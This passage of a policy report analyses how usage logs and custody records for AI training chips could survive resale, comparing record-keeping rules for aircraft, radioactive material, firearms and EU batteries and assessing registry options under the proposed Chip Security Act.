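| 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 24% |
| 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 3% |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 771 | 0.8% |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 | 0.06% |

The last row follows from two probabilities. A run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations spread over a year would occupy about 4,030 H100s, or 4.03% of the owner's chips. At 0.1 snapshots a day, the chance that one of those chips takes at least one snapshot in 30 days is $1-e^{-3}$, or 95%. Each inspection therefore has a 3.83% chance of finding evidence, and the number of inspections $n$ needed for a 90% chance overall is

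$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.9)}{\ln(1-0.0403\times 0.95)} \approx 59$$

Shavit's table gives 60 chip inspections a year. Over six years that makes 360, so more than 99.6% of the chips would leave the company without an inspector ever having read them. Inspectors looking for smaller training runs would read far more chips, but even at the scale of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, most would go unread.

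This is efficient while the owner keeps its chips, because the calculation assumes that the chips used in a forbidden run are still in the pool that inspectors sample. If the owner sells those 4,030 chips straight after the run, inspectors can sample its remaining chips for years and find no evidence of it.

One remedy is for inspectors to sample chips as they leave. Suppose the owner sells 5,000 chips, including all 4,030 from the run. A randomly chosen chip from the sale would have an 81% chance of carrying evidence, and checking two would give a 96% chance of finding some. If the owner instead spread the 4,030 chips evenly across its sales, inspectors would again need about 60 checks.

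Small sales are harder to check. If two chips in a lot of 50 were from the run, inspectors would have to examine 34 chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors could avoid this by treating all the chips that leave one seller as a single pool, however many buyers there are, but they would have to know about each sale in advance.

Alternatively, software could copy the log from every chip before it is sold. The logs are so small that 100,000 of them would fit on a memory stick. Inspectors would then need to visit only a sample of the chips, to check for physical tampering.

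### What happens to the keys when the owner changes

A log on the chip is useful only if it survives the handover. What could happen to the log depends partly on the chip's root of trust, the small protected part that checks its firmware and holds its keys. Two open designs for a root of trust are OpenTitan, which began as a Google project, and Caliptra, which comes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs. Shavit noted in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build Caliptra into their chips. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend either design as the basis for a "guarantee processor", which would monitor an AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

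OpenTitan distinguishes between the chip's creator, which makes it and installs its first secrets, and its owner, which decides what software runs on it afterwards. A transfer goes roughly as follows:

1. The current owner signs a request to unlock the chip. It can name the next owner's key, so that nobody else can claim the chip on the way.
2. The new owner loads a file containing its own public keys and signs it.
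3. The new owner signs a second request to activate those keys. The chip checks the signatures, replaces the old owner's keys and locks itself again.
4. The chip generates a new owner secret. It can no longer derive the keys that depended on the old one.

The creator's identity for the chip stays the same throughout, but the owner's identity changes, along with the keys for signing software and any keys that protect the owner's data.

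Whether a usage log survives a change of owner therefore depends on where the designers put it. If the chip encrypted the log with a key derived from the old owner's secret, nobody could read it on the chip after the fourth step. If the log belonged to the creator's part of the system and the chip signed it with its permanent identity, it could survive any number of ownership changes. OpenTitan does not come with a log of AI training, so a chip designer who wanted one that survives resale would have to add it and choose the second arrangement.

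Caliptra also has a permanent identity, which it derives from a secret in the chip's fuses. It can derive another, local identity by mixing in random data that an owner adds later. Its firmware needs the maker's signature and can require the owner's as well, so a new owner may be able to replace the seller's key while the permanent identity stays the same. Caliptra could sign a log, but it relies on the surrounding chip for long-term storage, so the chip's designer would have to provide protected memory for the log.

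Firmware creates another risk when a chip changes hands. Shavit points out that if the maker has ever signed a version without logging, the chip must refuse to reinstall it. Otherwise a buyer could install that version and keep the seller's entries but record none of its own. He also warns that owners might delay installing the logging firmware until just before an inspection, and suggests having chips prove remotely, before then, that they have updated. Without that proof, a later buyer could not tell whether the chip had been idle during an empty period in the log.

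### The Seagate hard drives

Used hard drives show what can happen when a device carries its own usage record and its seller profits from erasing it. In January 2025 a reader of the German technology site Heise bought two supposedly new Seagate server drives. The standard health readings, known as SMART, looked normal for new drives, but Seagate's more detailed readings, called FARM, showed that the drives had run for 10,000 and 15,000 hours. The reader complained and ordered replacements from another dealer, but those had run for 22,000 hours.

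Seagate confirmed that people can reset the SMART values and said the FARM figures were probably correct, according to Heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*. Tom's Hardware's *German Seagate customers say their 'new' hard drives were actually used* (2025) reports that the company blamed resellers who had not bought from official distributors. However, one of the two dealers in Heise's first report was on Seagate's list.

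The second set of readings exposed the fraud only because whoever reset the first set had missed the second or could not change it. The fraudsters soon adapted. Heise's *Ironwolf also affected* describes used drives with serial numbers taken from newer drives. The numbers were genuine, so a warranty check showed cover until 2029, although the FARM readings still showed a few thousand hours of use. Heise expected Seagate to become suspicious by the second warranty claim on the same number, because the fraudsters were probably using each number many times.

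Then they changed the FARM hours too. Heise's *Even more sophisticated* reports that the total running time no longer revealed that the drives were used, so buyers had to check the hours recorded for the individual read/write heads. Seagate acknowledged that people with enough knowledge could clear the logs behind FARM. The head readings were also confusing, because a popular testing program mistakenly displayed them in seconds.

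In May, Seagate's security teams and Malaysian authorities raided a workshop outside Kuala Lumpur, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate spins up a raid on a counterfeit hard drive workshop*. Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* reports that they seized almost 700 Seagate drives and found others connected to equipment for resetting SMART values.

Hard drives have different electronics from AI chips, so none of this proves that anyone can rewrite an Nvidia InfoROM. But chip sellers have a similar motive to tamper, since a chip with fewer recorded hours of use and memory errors should sell for more. An owner hiding a forbidden training run would have a much stronger motive than someone selling a used drive.

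Keeping several counters helps for a while, since a cheat has to find them all and make them agree. It is safer to have the chip sign its readings and to keep a dated copy where the seller cannot reach it. A later reading lower than the copy would then reveal a reset, even if every counter on the chip agreed. A chip registry would similarly expose the stolen serial numbers by showing the same number in two data centres, which a buyer looking at a single chip could not see.

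### What a buyer could learn about the seller

A buyer can also learn about the seller from a log that survives the sale. Shavit's safeguards limit what the inspector sees but do not stop a later owner, who could well be a competitor, from reading the log.

Even the timing of the hashes would show when the seller's cluster was running and when it was down, if a buyer had enough of its chips. A single chip takes a snapshot only about every ten days, but 1,000 chips that had worked together would have about 100 entries for each day, or four an hour.

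Repeated hashes could reveal more about how the seller used the chip. If the firmware always hashed the weights the same way, a chip serving one model for months would log the same value repeatedly. A buyer could use this to tell when the seller switched from training to serving, and how long it kept each model in use. If the weights were public, the buyer could identify the model by hashing likely fragments and looking for a match.

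A small change to the design would prevent the matching, though the times would still be visible. The chip could add a random number to each snapshot before hashing it, so that identical weights gave different hashes. The owner would store the random number with the snapshot and hand over both when an inspector asked.

The chip could hide those as well by encrypting each entry with an auditor's public key before writing it to the log. The buyer would hold the log but couldn't read it, and the auditor could decrypt it with the matching private key. Encryption might add 100 bytes to an entry, which would bring six years of records to about 30 kilobytes. The chip could fill the unused space with dummy entries so that the log's length wouldn't reveal the number of real ones.

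Anyone who stole the auditor's key could read the history of every chip that used it, and if the auditor lost the key, nobody could read the logs. A chip that works for eight years or longer would probably outlast the auditor's first key, so the firmware would need a secure way to switch to a new one. Companies might also object to a foreign auditor holding the only key. Requiring two auditors to open a log together would ease that worry, but it would let either of them block an inspection.

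The other approach is to read the log out at the sale and seal it. The chip would sign a complete copy of its log along with its running time, and the seller would send the copy to the recipient specified in the rules. The firmware would then erase the seller's entries from the chip, or block access to them, and start a new section for the buyer. The buyer would receive only the date, the counter readings and a 32-byte fingerprint of the closed section. These would show which work took place before the purchase without revealing what it was.

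For an ordinary sale, copying the log off the chip protects the records better than leaving them there, because the evidence survives even if nobody can find the chip again. It would also fit more easily with sellers' usual practice of erasing equipment before disposing of it. But it requires a working chip and a cooperative seller. A lender that repossesses a cluster may have neither, and a smuggler will not provide a copy. For those transfers, an encrypted log left on the chip might be the only record to survive, so a careful design would include both methods. The extra storage is trivial, but chipmakers would have to build the firmware and maintain it for as long as the chips stayed in use.

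## How do other industries pass on the records of long-lived equipment?

Usage logs for AI chips are still a proposal, so nobody has yet had to write rules for handing them over at a sale. American regulators have had similar rules for aircraft, radioactive material and firearms for decades. European regulators have written them for electric-vehicle batteries, but companies do not have to start keeping those records until 2027.

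### Aircraft

US law divides an aircraft's maintenance records into two groups, according to *§ 91.417 Maintenance records* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. The first group describes each piece of work, with the date and the signature of the person who approved the aircraft's return to service. The owner or operator must keep these records for a year, or until other work repeats or supersedes it.

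The second group describes the aircraft's present condition. It includes the total hours flown by the airframe and each engine, the time since required overhauls, and the status of safety orders that apply to it. The owner must keep these records while it owns the aircraft and pass them to the buyer when it sells the aircraft.

The seller also hands over any remaining records from the first group, although the buyer can let the seller keep the papers. According to § 91.419, as reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED*, a buyer who agrees to this must still produce them if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or accident investigators ask. Inspectors can therefore always go to the buyer for the records, even when the seller has them.

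Section 91.417 does not designate an archive for the records of an owner that goes out of business. The owner's creditors have a reason to keep the records, because an aircraft would probably lose much of its value without them. FAA's *AC 43-9C* (1998), a guidance circular, warns that missing or inadequate records may invalidate an aircraft's airworthiness certificate.

Life-limited parts are closer to AI chips, because mechanics move them from one machine to another. Owners must replace these parts after a set number of hours or flight cycles, even if they still look sound. Under eCFR's *§ 43.10 Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts*, anyone who removes one must take steps to deter its use beyond the limit. They can keep a record of the part's serial number and the life it has used, put the same details on a tag, or mark the part itself. They can also store it apart from usable parts,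 or mutilate it so that nobody can repair it or make it look airworthy. The record, tag or mark goes with the part when it is sold, unless the seller mutilates the part first.

This rule came about because accident investigations and routine checks had found expired parts installed on aircraft (FAA, 2000). Existing rules already banned installing them, but the FAA was concerned about what happened to the parts after they reached their limits.

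Records that travel with a part can also be forged. AOG Technics was a parts trader that Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala ran from his home office in England. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* reports that between January 2019 and July 2023 the company sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates, the documents that guarantee a part is airworthy. Zamora altered genuine certificates on his computer, created false shipping memos to suggest that he had bought directly from manufacturers such as Safran, and invented employees to sign the paperwork. Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reports that thousands of the parts were second-hand and that the documents misstated their origin and status.

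The fraud began to come to light when a bolt supplied to the Portuguese airline TAP did not fit an engine, according to the Turkish news report *Uçakları yere indiren dolandırıcılık* by TRT Haber. An airline asked Safran to check a certificate, and Safran recognised it as fake. Regulators in Britain, the EU and the US issued safety alerts, and airlines grounded planes. TRT Haber also reports that American Airlines found the parts in 28 of its engines, although it had never bought from AOG directly.

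The Serious Fraud Office puts the losses to airlines and manufacturers at more than £39.3 million, nearly six times the £6.9 million value of the parts. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On 23 February 2026 Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. He was also banned from serving as a company director for eight years.

So for more than four years, a forger could rely on customers not checking with the company named on the certificate. Signed readings from a chip would make that check routine, but they would not show where the chip had been. The buyer would still need a custody record from someone other than the seller.

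### Radioactive material

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies and hospitals to hold byproduct material, which includes radioactive isotopes made in reactors. eCFR's *§ 30.51 Records* requires each licensee to record what it receives, transfers and disposes of. These custody records do not describe each use of the material.

The licensee keeps its record of receipt for as long as it has the material and for three years after transferring or disposing of it. It generally keeps the record of a transfer for three years after the transfer. A hospital that received a source in 2026 and passed it to another licensee in 2036 would keep both records until 2039. The licensee keeps disposal records until the NRC ends every licence that authorises the disposal.

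Some records must be passed on when a licensee transfers its activities or its licence ends. If a company is authorised to hold unsealed radioactive material with a half-life of more than 120 days, and another company takes over its licensed activities, the new licensee receives certain disposal records and is responsible for them until the licence ends. The records must go to an NRC regional office before then. eCFR's *§ 70.51 Records requirements* sets out the same arrangement for special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Before its licence ends, every § 30.51 licensee must also send the NRC the records needed to decommission the site.

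The regulator has some leverage because a company must deal with the records before it can end its licence. An AI company that closes has no comparable licence to give up.

The licensee must also protect its records from tampering and loss. It may store them electronically only if the system can produce legible, accurate and complete copies throughout the retention period.

The three-year limit leaves a gap in the history of material that changes hands often. Suppose company A transfers a radioactive source to company B in 2026, and B transfers it to company C in 2030. A can discard its records in 2029 and B in 2033. An investigator who visits C in 2034 can learn that the source came from B, but may find no record of A. If the source contains caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years, most of its radioactivity will remain in 2034. The NRC tracks the most dangerous sealed sources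 in a separate national database, which is more like the chip registry that Shavit's inspectors would need.

A handover rule also works only if the departing holder follows it. In 1985 a radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved out of its building and left behind a machine containing caesium-137, without notifying the licensing authority. Two years later, scavengers took the machine apart for scrap, and four people died. American rules did not apply there, but records could be abandoned in the same way under any system that relies on a failing company to report its closure.

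### Firearms

A licensed US gun dealer records every gun that comes in and goes out, and completes a form for each sale to an unlicensed buyer. The dealer keeps these records instead of passing them to the buyer, so that when police recover a gun at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can use its serial number to trace it to a purchaser.

When a firearms dealer closes, its records go to whoever takes over the business. If nobody does, the dealer has 30 days to deliver them to ATF, under eCFR's *§ 478.127 Discontinuance of business*. In its guidance, ATF tells a dealer with a successor to underline the final entry in each record and note the transfer date, which shows where one dealer's responsibility ended. The successor can keep the old records or send them to ATF.

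The resulting archive held about 1.3 billion images in June 2025, with 6.8 million records arriving each month, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). Staff cannot search the images by a person's name. They can search by serial number, according to *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026), an article published by the gun-control group Everytown.

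With a chip registry that worked only in this direction, an inspector could look up who had a particular chip but could not list all the chips a company owned. Shavit's inspectors would need that list to draw their random sample.

Private resale is the system's main weakness. Dealers' records do not cover sales between private owners, and ATF notes that older guns are more likely to have changed hands this way. A trace may therefore lead to someone who sold the gun years earlier. A chip registry that recorded only sales by the maker and distributors would have the same problem after the first private resale.

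The retention period has been in dispute for decades. Dealers originally had to keep the records permanently, but in 1985 ATF cut the period to 20 years, arguing that investigators used older records too rarely to justify the cost. In 2022 ATF again required dealers to keep their records until they closed. On 6 May 2026 it proposed returning to a fixed period, either 20 or 30 years from the sale, and limiting how long ATF itself keeps the records of closed dealers. The comment period ended on 4 August, and the change was still a proposal in late September, when Parsons wrote about it.

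ATF bases its case on the share of successful traces that need old records:

| Financial year | Traces that identified a purchaser | Using records over 20 years old | Share of total | Using records over 30 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 210,312 | 56,620 | 27% | 23,758 |
| 2019 | 308,660 | 55,421 | 18% | 25,710 |
| 2024 | 464,325 | 49,920 | 11% | 29,377 |

The share fell mainly because the total number of traces more than doubled. The number that used records over 20 years old dropped by only 12%, while the number that used records over 30 years old rose by 24%. Old records therefore matter to a smaller proportion of cases, but investigators still use them.

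ATF also seems to have undercounted the benefit of the longer option. It says that keeping records for 30 years instead of 20 would have allowed almost 10,000 more successful traces in 2024, but its own table implies about 20,500. The lower figure matches the number of traces that used records between 25 and 30 years old.

ATF also points to its experience before 2022, when dealers could destroy old records. In the 2021 financial year, only 1,349 of 528,058 traces failed because a dealer had destroyed the records. But that is weak evidence of what would happen if ATF also had to purge its own archive, which by its estimate contains 500 million images more than 20 years old.

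Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) opposes the change because it would let dealers destroy millions of records and require ATF to do the same. Parsons estimates that the change could hinder roughly 50,000 traces a year. About that many traces used records over 20 years old in 2024. The estimate is best read as an upper limit for the 20-year option, because some dealers would probably keep their records longer than required. The equivalent limit for a 30-year period would be about 29,000 traces a year.

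Gun Owners of America objects from the other side, considering the proposal a step in the right direction but inadequate. It sees the government's long-term storage of these records as effectively a gun registry, which federal law prohibits, according to Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026). Parsons responds that four provisions of federal law already prevent such a registry.

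ATF's treatment of manufacturers and importers shows one way to reduce this conflict. They would still have to keep permanent records of the guns they make or import. Those records help prosecutors prove that a gun crossed state or national borders, and they usually do not identify its final owner. Rules for chips could similarly base how long a record must be kept on how much it reveals about the people or companies involved.

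### Electric-vehicle batteries

The EU's battery passport is the only one of the four systems designed from the start as a digital record. Regulation 2023/1542, as adopted, requires a passport for every electric-vehicle battery, light-vehicle battery (such as those in electric bicycles) and larger industrial battery placed on the EU market from 18 February 2027. Anyone can open the passport by scanning a QR code on the battery, but what they can see depends on who they are.

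Part of the passport describes the battery model, including its maker and chemistry. Another part describes the individual battery and its use, including its state of health, how many times it has been charged and discharged, the temperatures it has operated in, and any accidents.

The public can see the general information. Authorities can also see reports showing that the battery meets the regulation's requirements. People with a legitimate interest, such as a company that wants to repair, reuse or recycle the battery, can see data on the individual battery.

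The company that first places the battery on the market is responsible for the passport. It can pay another firm to store the data, but that firm may not sell the data or reuse it for its own purposes. If a driver sells the car, the company remains responsible for the passport, so private owners don't have to keep the records.

Responsibility does move when a company gives the battery a second life, for example by turning it into storage for a solar farm. The company that puts the battery back on the market creates a new passport, linked to the old one. Once the battery becomes waste, responsibility passes to the producer, an organisation acting for producers, or a waste operator. The passport ceases to exist after the battery is recycled.

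The regulation also requires the passport to remain available if the company responsible for it closes. This requirement is untested, because no company has yet gone bankrupt while running a mandatory passport.

The passport has two foreseeable weak points. Much of the usage data will come from the battery's own electronics, so anyone who can reset those could put false figures into the passport, much as the fraudsters did with Seagate's hard drives. Ending the passport after recycling could also make it easier to reuse a dead battery's serial number, unless someone keeps at least a list of the numbers that are no longer valid.

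### Where the comparisons with chips break down

The four systems give the records to different people after a sale:

| | Aircraft | Radioactive material | Firearms | EU batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is recorded | Maintenance, hours flown and life used by parts | Receipt, transfer and disposal | Dealers' acquisitions and sales | Composition, condition and use |
| Holder before a sale | Owner or operator | Licensee | Dealer | Company that placed the battery on the market |
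| Holder after a sale | Buyer, though the seller may store some papers | Buyer and seller each keep their own | The dealer that made the sale | The same company, until another gives the battery a second life |
| If the holder closes | § 91.417 names no archive | Some records go to a successor or the NRC | Records go to a successor or ATF | The passport must remain available |
| If the object is destroyed | A mutilated part can be transferred without its record | Disposal records last until the licence ends | The retention period does not change | The passport ends after recycling |
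| Main weakness | Forged documents | Older transfers drop out of the records | Private resales go unrecorded | Untested |

Aircraft records survive largely because buyers want them. An airline needs to know how long an engine has run, both for safety and to resell it later. Someone buying a used H100 has similar reasons to want its running time and memory-error counts, but little reason to care which model it trained. That part of the record mainly serves inspectors, and it could expose the seller's trade secrets or wrongdoing. The chip also works just as well without it. Regulators could try to create demand by refusing to register a used chip that came without its usage record, but this might punish a buyer for something the seller did.

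The aviation rules also let aircraft owners discard much of the detail that an AI inspector would want. Owners can discard descriptions of old repairs after a year because a mechanic can often rely on the latest inspection and the total hours. But an inspector looking for a forbidden training run needs evidence from particular days.

Radioactive material is itself dangerous, so the regulator mainly needs to know where it is now and how its last holder disposed of it. Losing the records of older transfers may therefore be tolerable. But a chip that trained a dangerous model is no more dangerous afterwards than any other chip of the same type. The model may be running somewhere else by then, and a company that sold the chip years ago could have the most useful evidence about the model.

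The firearms system is a better precedent for custody records than for usage records. It can identify who bought a gun, while police establish what happened at the crime scene by other means. A forbidden training run may leave nothing comparable to a crime scene, so inspectors might have no reason to trace a chip until they had read its log. Most owners of data-centre chips are companies, so the privacy objections to a register of private gun owners would apply less to them, but they would have trade secrets to protect.

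The battery passport is the closest match to the record a chip would need, because it covers how the battery is used and continues into its second life. But charge cycles and temperatures mostly show how worn a battery is, and they reveal much less about its owner's business than a log of AI training would. The passport's separate levels of access may be the easiest feature to copy, since encrypting a chip's log for an auditor would already prevent buyers from reading earlier owners' entries.

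## Who should hold the records after a chip is sold?

Suppose company A trains models on 2,000 H100s throughout 2027 and 2028, then sells the chips to company B in January 2029. In 2031, an inspector wants to know what the chips were used for in March 2027. The inspector needs a custody record showing that A had the chips then, along with A's snapshots and training transcripts. Lawmakers could make A, B, the chip's maker, a public registry, or an independent escrow holder responsible for keeping these records. An escrow holder stores files for other companies and releases them only on agreed conditions.

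All five could probably handle an ordinary sale between two honest companies in one country. The table shows how each would do in harder cases.

| Custodian | Seller goes bankrupt | Chip is sold abroad | Buyer is a competitor | Seller has something to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Files may disappear | Files stay within reach of the seller's regulator | Buyer sees nothing | Seller can delete the files |
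| Buyer | Files survive | Files leave the country too | Buyer gets the seller's secrets | Buyer has only what the seller gave it |
| Maker | Maker's data survive | Maker can follow the chip if the new owner cooperates | Safe, unless the maker also competes with the seller | Seller cannot delete the data, but the maker profits from chip sales |
| Registry | Custody record survives | A national registry may lose track of the chip | Safe if the registry limits access | Seller may report a false buyer |
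| Escrow holder | Files survive if someone pays for storage | Files stay where the parties agreed | Safe if the files are encrypted | Only files deposited before the sale are sure to help |

### The seller and the buyer

The seller is the obvious choice to hold the usage records because it already has them and its staff can explain them. Selling the chips abroad makes little difference, since the seller's files and managers stay where they were. But the seller could delete the files, or go bankrupt and stop paying for storage. Fines would do little to deter a company about to close.

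Giving the files to the buyer would protect them from A's bankruptcy, but B would have little reason to look after them. At the rate in Shavit's example, each chip would take about 73 snapshots in two years. At up to 80 gigabytes each, the snapshots from all 2,000 chips could fill 11,700 terabytes. B would pay to store another company's data, and if it competed with A, it would also have pieces of A's models. B also could not tell whether A had left anything out.

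The buyer is better suited to keeping small records that it cannot read, such as an encrypted log on the chip. It also needs to keep proof of when it took control of the chip, so that an inspector does not blame it for the seller's work.

### The maker

Nvidia has taken on part of the maker's role through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service it now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use. Nvidia will use the service during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after they reach customers, but it has not said how it will penalise customers who fail to comply.

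Fleet Intelligence also collects some usage data. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes how software at the customer's site measures how busy the GPUs are, how heavily they use memory, and how well the links between them perform, then sends the readings to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform. Readings stored there could outlast the customer and help an inspector recognise a large training run, although they would not identify the model being trained.

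The customer installs and manages this software, so a buyer might not reinstall it after a sale. Nvidia could require customers to use it to get warranty cover or driver updates, but that would give one company a lot of power over its customers.

The maker also has a conflict of interest. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, is under investigation in the United States over suspected diversion of chips to China and denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying Nvidia had studied all its GPU deployments and "counted every one". The count may be correct, but Nvidia earned money from those sales, so a regulator would want someone else to check it.

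Some chip makers also compete with their customers. For example, an AI lab that trains on Google's TPUs might object to Google keeping detailed records of the lab's work.

### A registry or an escrow holder

A registry suits custody records because it can keep them after the seller and buyer have both closed. It can also compare their reports of a sale. If the seller reports selling 2,000 chips and the buyer reports receiving 1,900, someone has to account for the other 100. This check fails if the seller invents a buyer, so the registry must also confirm that the buyer exists and has the chips.

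Storing snapshots and transcripts in a registry would be riskier because it would put many companies' secrets in one place. Foreign companies might also refuse to send files to a registry run by the US government. An international registry could be easier for them to accept, but governments would have to agree on who runs it and who may search it.

An escrow holder could keep the usage records instead. Software companies already use escrow for source code, so that a customer can get the code if its supplier fails. For AI chips, the holder would check each snapshot against its hash on arrival and store it encrypted, with an auditor holding the key. A company could no longer destroy the evidence by deleting its own copies.

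If A deposited its files only when it sold the chips, it could first spend two years deleting whatever it wanted to hide. The hashes would show that snapshots were missing, but nobody could recover them. Regular deposits would prevent this, but they would be expensive, and most of the files would never interest an inspector. A cheaper scheme would leave the files with A and move them to escrow only if A closed or sold the business that made them. An insurance policy or prepaid fee would have to cover the cost, since A might have no money left. The escrow holder could fail too, so the contract should name a replacement.

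### What the registry proposals would record

Most published proposals focus on tracking who has each chip. Inspectors would use Shavit's proposed directory of chip owners to see which chips they can sample from each company. The directory would be updated when a chip is resold or damaged. The damage reports matter because an owner could otherwise claim that a missing chip had broken. The directory would show which company to ask about a chip, but the evidence of what the chip computed would stay in the chip's log and the owner's files.

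In 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed an international registry of AI chips. Makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and each chip would have an identifier that is hard to fake. Governments could then add up how much computing power a company or country owns, but they could not tell from the total whether the chips had trained a large model or served thousands of small customers.

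*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) would require updating the registry whenever someone sells a chip. A chain-of-custody proposal from June 2025 would also track the hardware from one holder to the next.

A registry would also need to require an update after a merger or a loan default, when control of a chip can change without a sale. It should keep old entries instead of overwriting them. An inspector asking about March 2027 needs to know who had the chip then, and a list of present owners would name only the current owner.

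### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department the power to build part of such a registry. Cotton (2025) introduced the original bill in the Senate. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a longer version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill.

Both would let the department verify who owns an exported chip and where it is. The department could also "maintain a record" of covered chips, including each one's location and current end-user, but it would not be required to.

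The versions differ on who must supply the information:

| | Cotton's Senate bill | Huizenga's House amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Exported chips must have location verification | Exported chips must have a mechanism to detect illegal diversion |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Who can be made to supply data for the record | Holders of an export licence or other authorisation | Anyone involved in activities such as design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export |
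| Checks on what a chip is running | The department must assess "workload verification methods" | No specific mention |
| Retention period for the record | None | None |

The difference matters for second-hand chips. If a Malaysian company sells its chips to another company in Malaysia, the seller may never have held a US licence. The department could require information from the seller under Huizenga's text, because the seller was involved in the sale, and perhaps also from whoever guards the building. Under Cotton's text, the department might have to rely on the original exporter, which may know nothing about the resale. Under either text, the department could struggle to make a foreign company comply if that company had no business in the United States.

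Huizenga's mechanism does not have to be electronic, so the department could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, or signed statements from a US-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips. It could also accept location checks over the internet. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that periodic audits might be predictable, which would let a cheater move chips before the auditors arrive. The text does not require advance notice, so the department could audit at random times.

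An inspector investigating past use might find no record of a chip's earlier end-users. The text requires the department to list the current end-user but not previous ones, and it sets no retention period, so the department could replace A's name with B's after a sale. The department could also choose to keep every entry indefinitely. Congress could remove the uncertainty by requiring a dated history of end-users.

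The record would also leave out chips in the United States, because Huizenga's amendment states that nothing in it directs the department to apply the requirements to them. If A used its chips in Virginia for two years and then sold them to a company in Malaysia, the record might begin in 2029, after the training the inspector wants to know about. AI companies tend to train their leading models on fairly new chips, so the record could miss the most useful part of a chip's history.

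The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that senators planned to include the Act in their version of the defence bill. Negotiators from both chambers then had to agree on a common text.

On 4 December Eastland reported that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Act in the defence bill. People familiar with the talks told her that the Act had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill, so it was not confirmed that the record-keeping power would survive. It probably will, because both Cotton's and Huizenga's versions contain it. The requirement Eastland describes, for either location tracking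 or inventory monitoring, is closer to Huizenga's version than to Cotton's.

### Can the tracking be done?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman co-sponsoring the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

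Nvidia's later actions are better evidence than a private conversation. Nvidia would have little reason to make neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence if the software could not locate chips whose owners cooperate. Locating a chip whose owner wants to hide it is harder, and Nvidia has not shown that its software can do that.

One method measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and reference servers in several places, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains. If the round trip takes time $t$ and the signal travels at speed $v$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server cannot be more than

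$$d \leq \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must therefore be within 1,000 kilometres, since the signal travels both ways. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the signal travel faster. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The chip must sign its reply, or a different machine near the server could answer for it.

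This method can show that a chip is probably still in the right country, but it cannot detect a sale if the buyer leaves the servers in the same building. Someone would still have to report the sale to the registry.

### Security, cost and privacy

Any channel that lets outsiders query a chip could also give attackers a way in. The DCGM Exporter servers left open to the internet make this a reasonable concern. A registry would be another target, because it would show where large numbers of valuable chips were.

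Chip companies also worry that customers will suspect a "kill switch", a hidden way to turn off their chips. Jacobs reports that Nvidia says its monitoring software cannot disable a GPU and that customers can inspect the code. Huizenga's amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or mechanisms that meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. These limits address remote shutdown better than data theft. A registry could reduce the risk of data theft by storing precise locations separately from owners' names and letting inspectors look up only the chips they are investigating.

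The estimated cost to the government is small. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

In the same estimate, the Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of the bill's mandate on private companies below $214 million a year. It counted only what companies that do not need a licence would spend to supply information. It left out the cost of meeting new licence conditions, including any security mechanism, because federal law does not treat those conditions as mandates. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the Act could create compliance costs for Nvidia.

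The choice of mechanism would affect those costs. In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that signal-based location checks were the cheapest option, Infobae reports. Software can check thousands of chips from one place, without inspectors having to travel. But the price of location checks is a poor guide to the cost of logging computation, which would need new firmware and much more storage.

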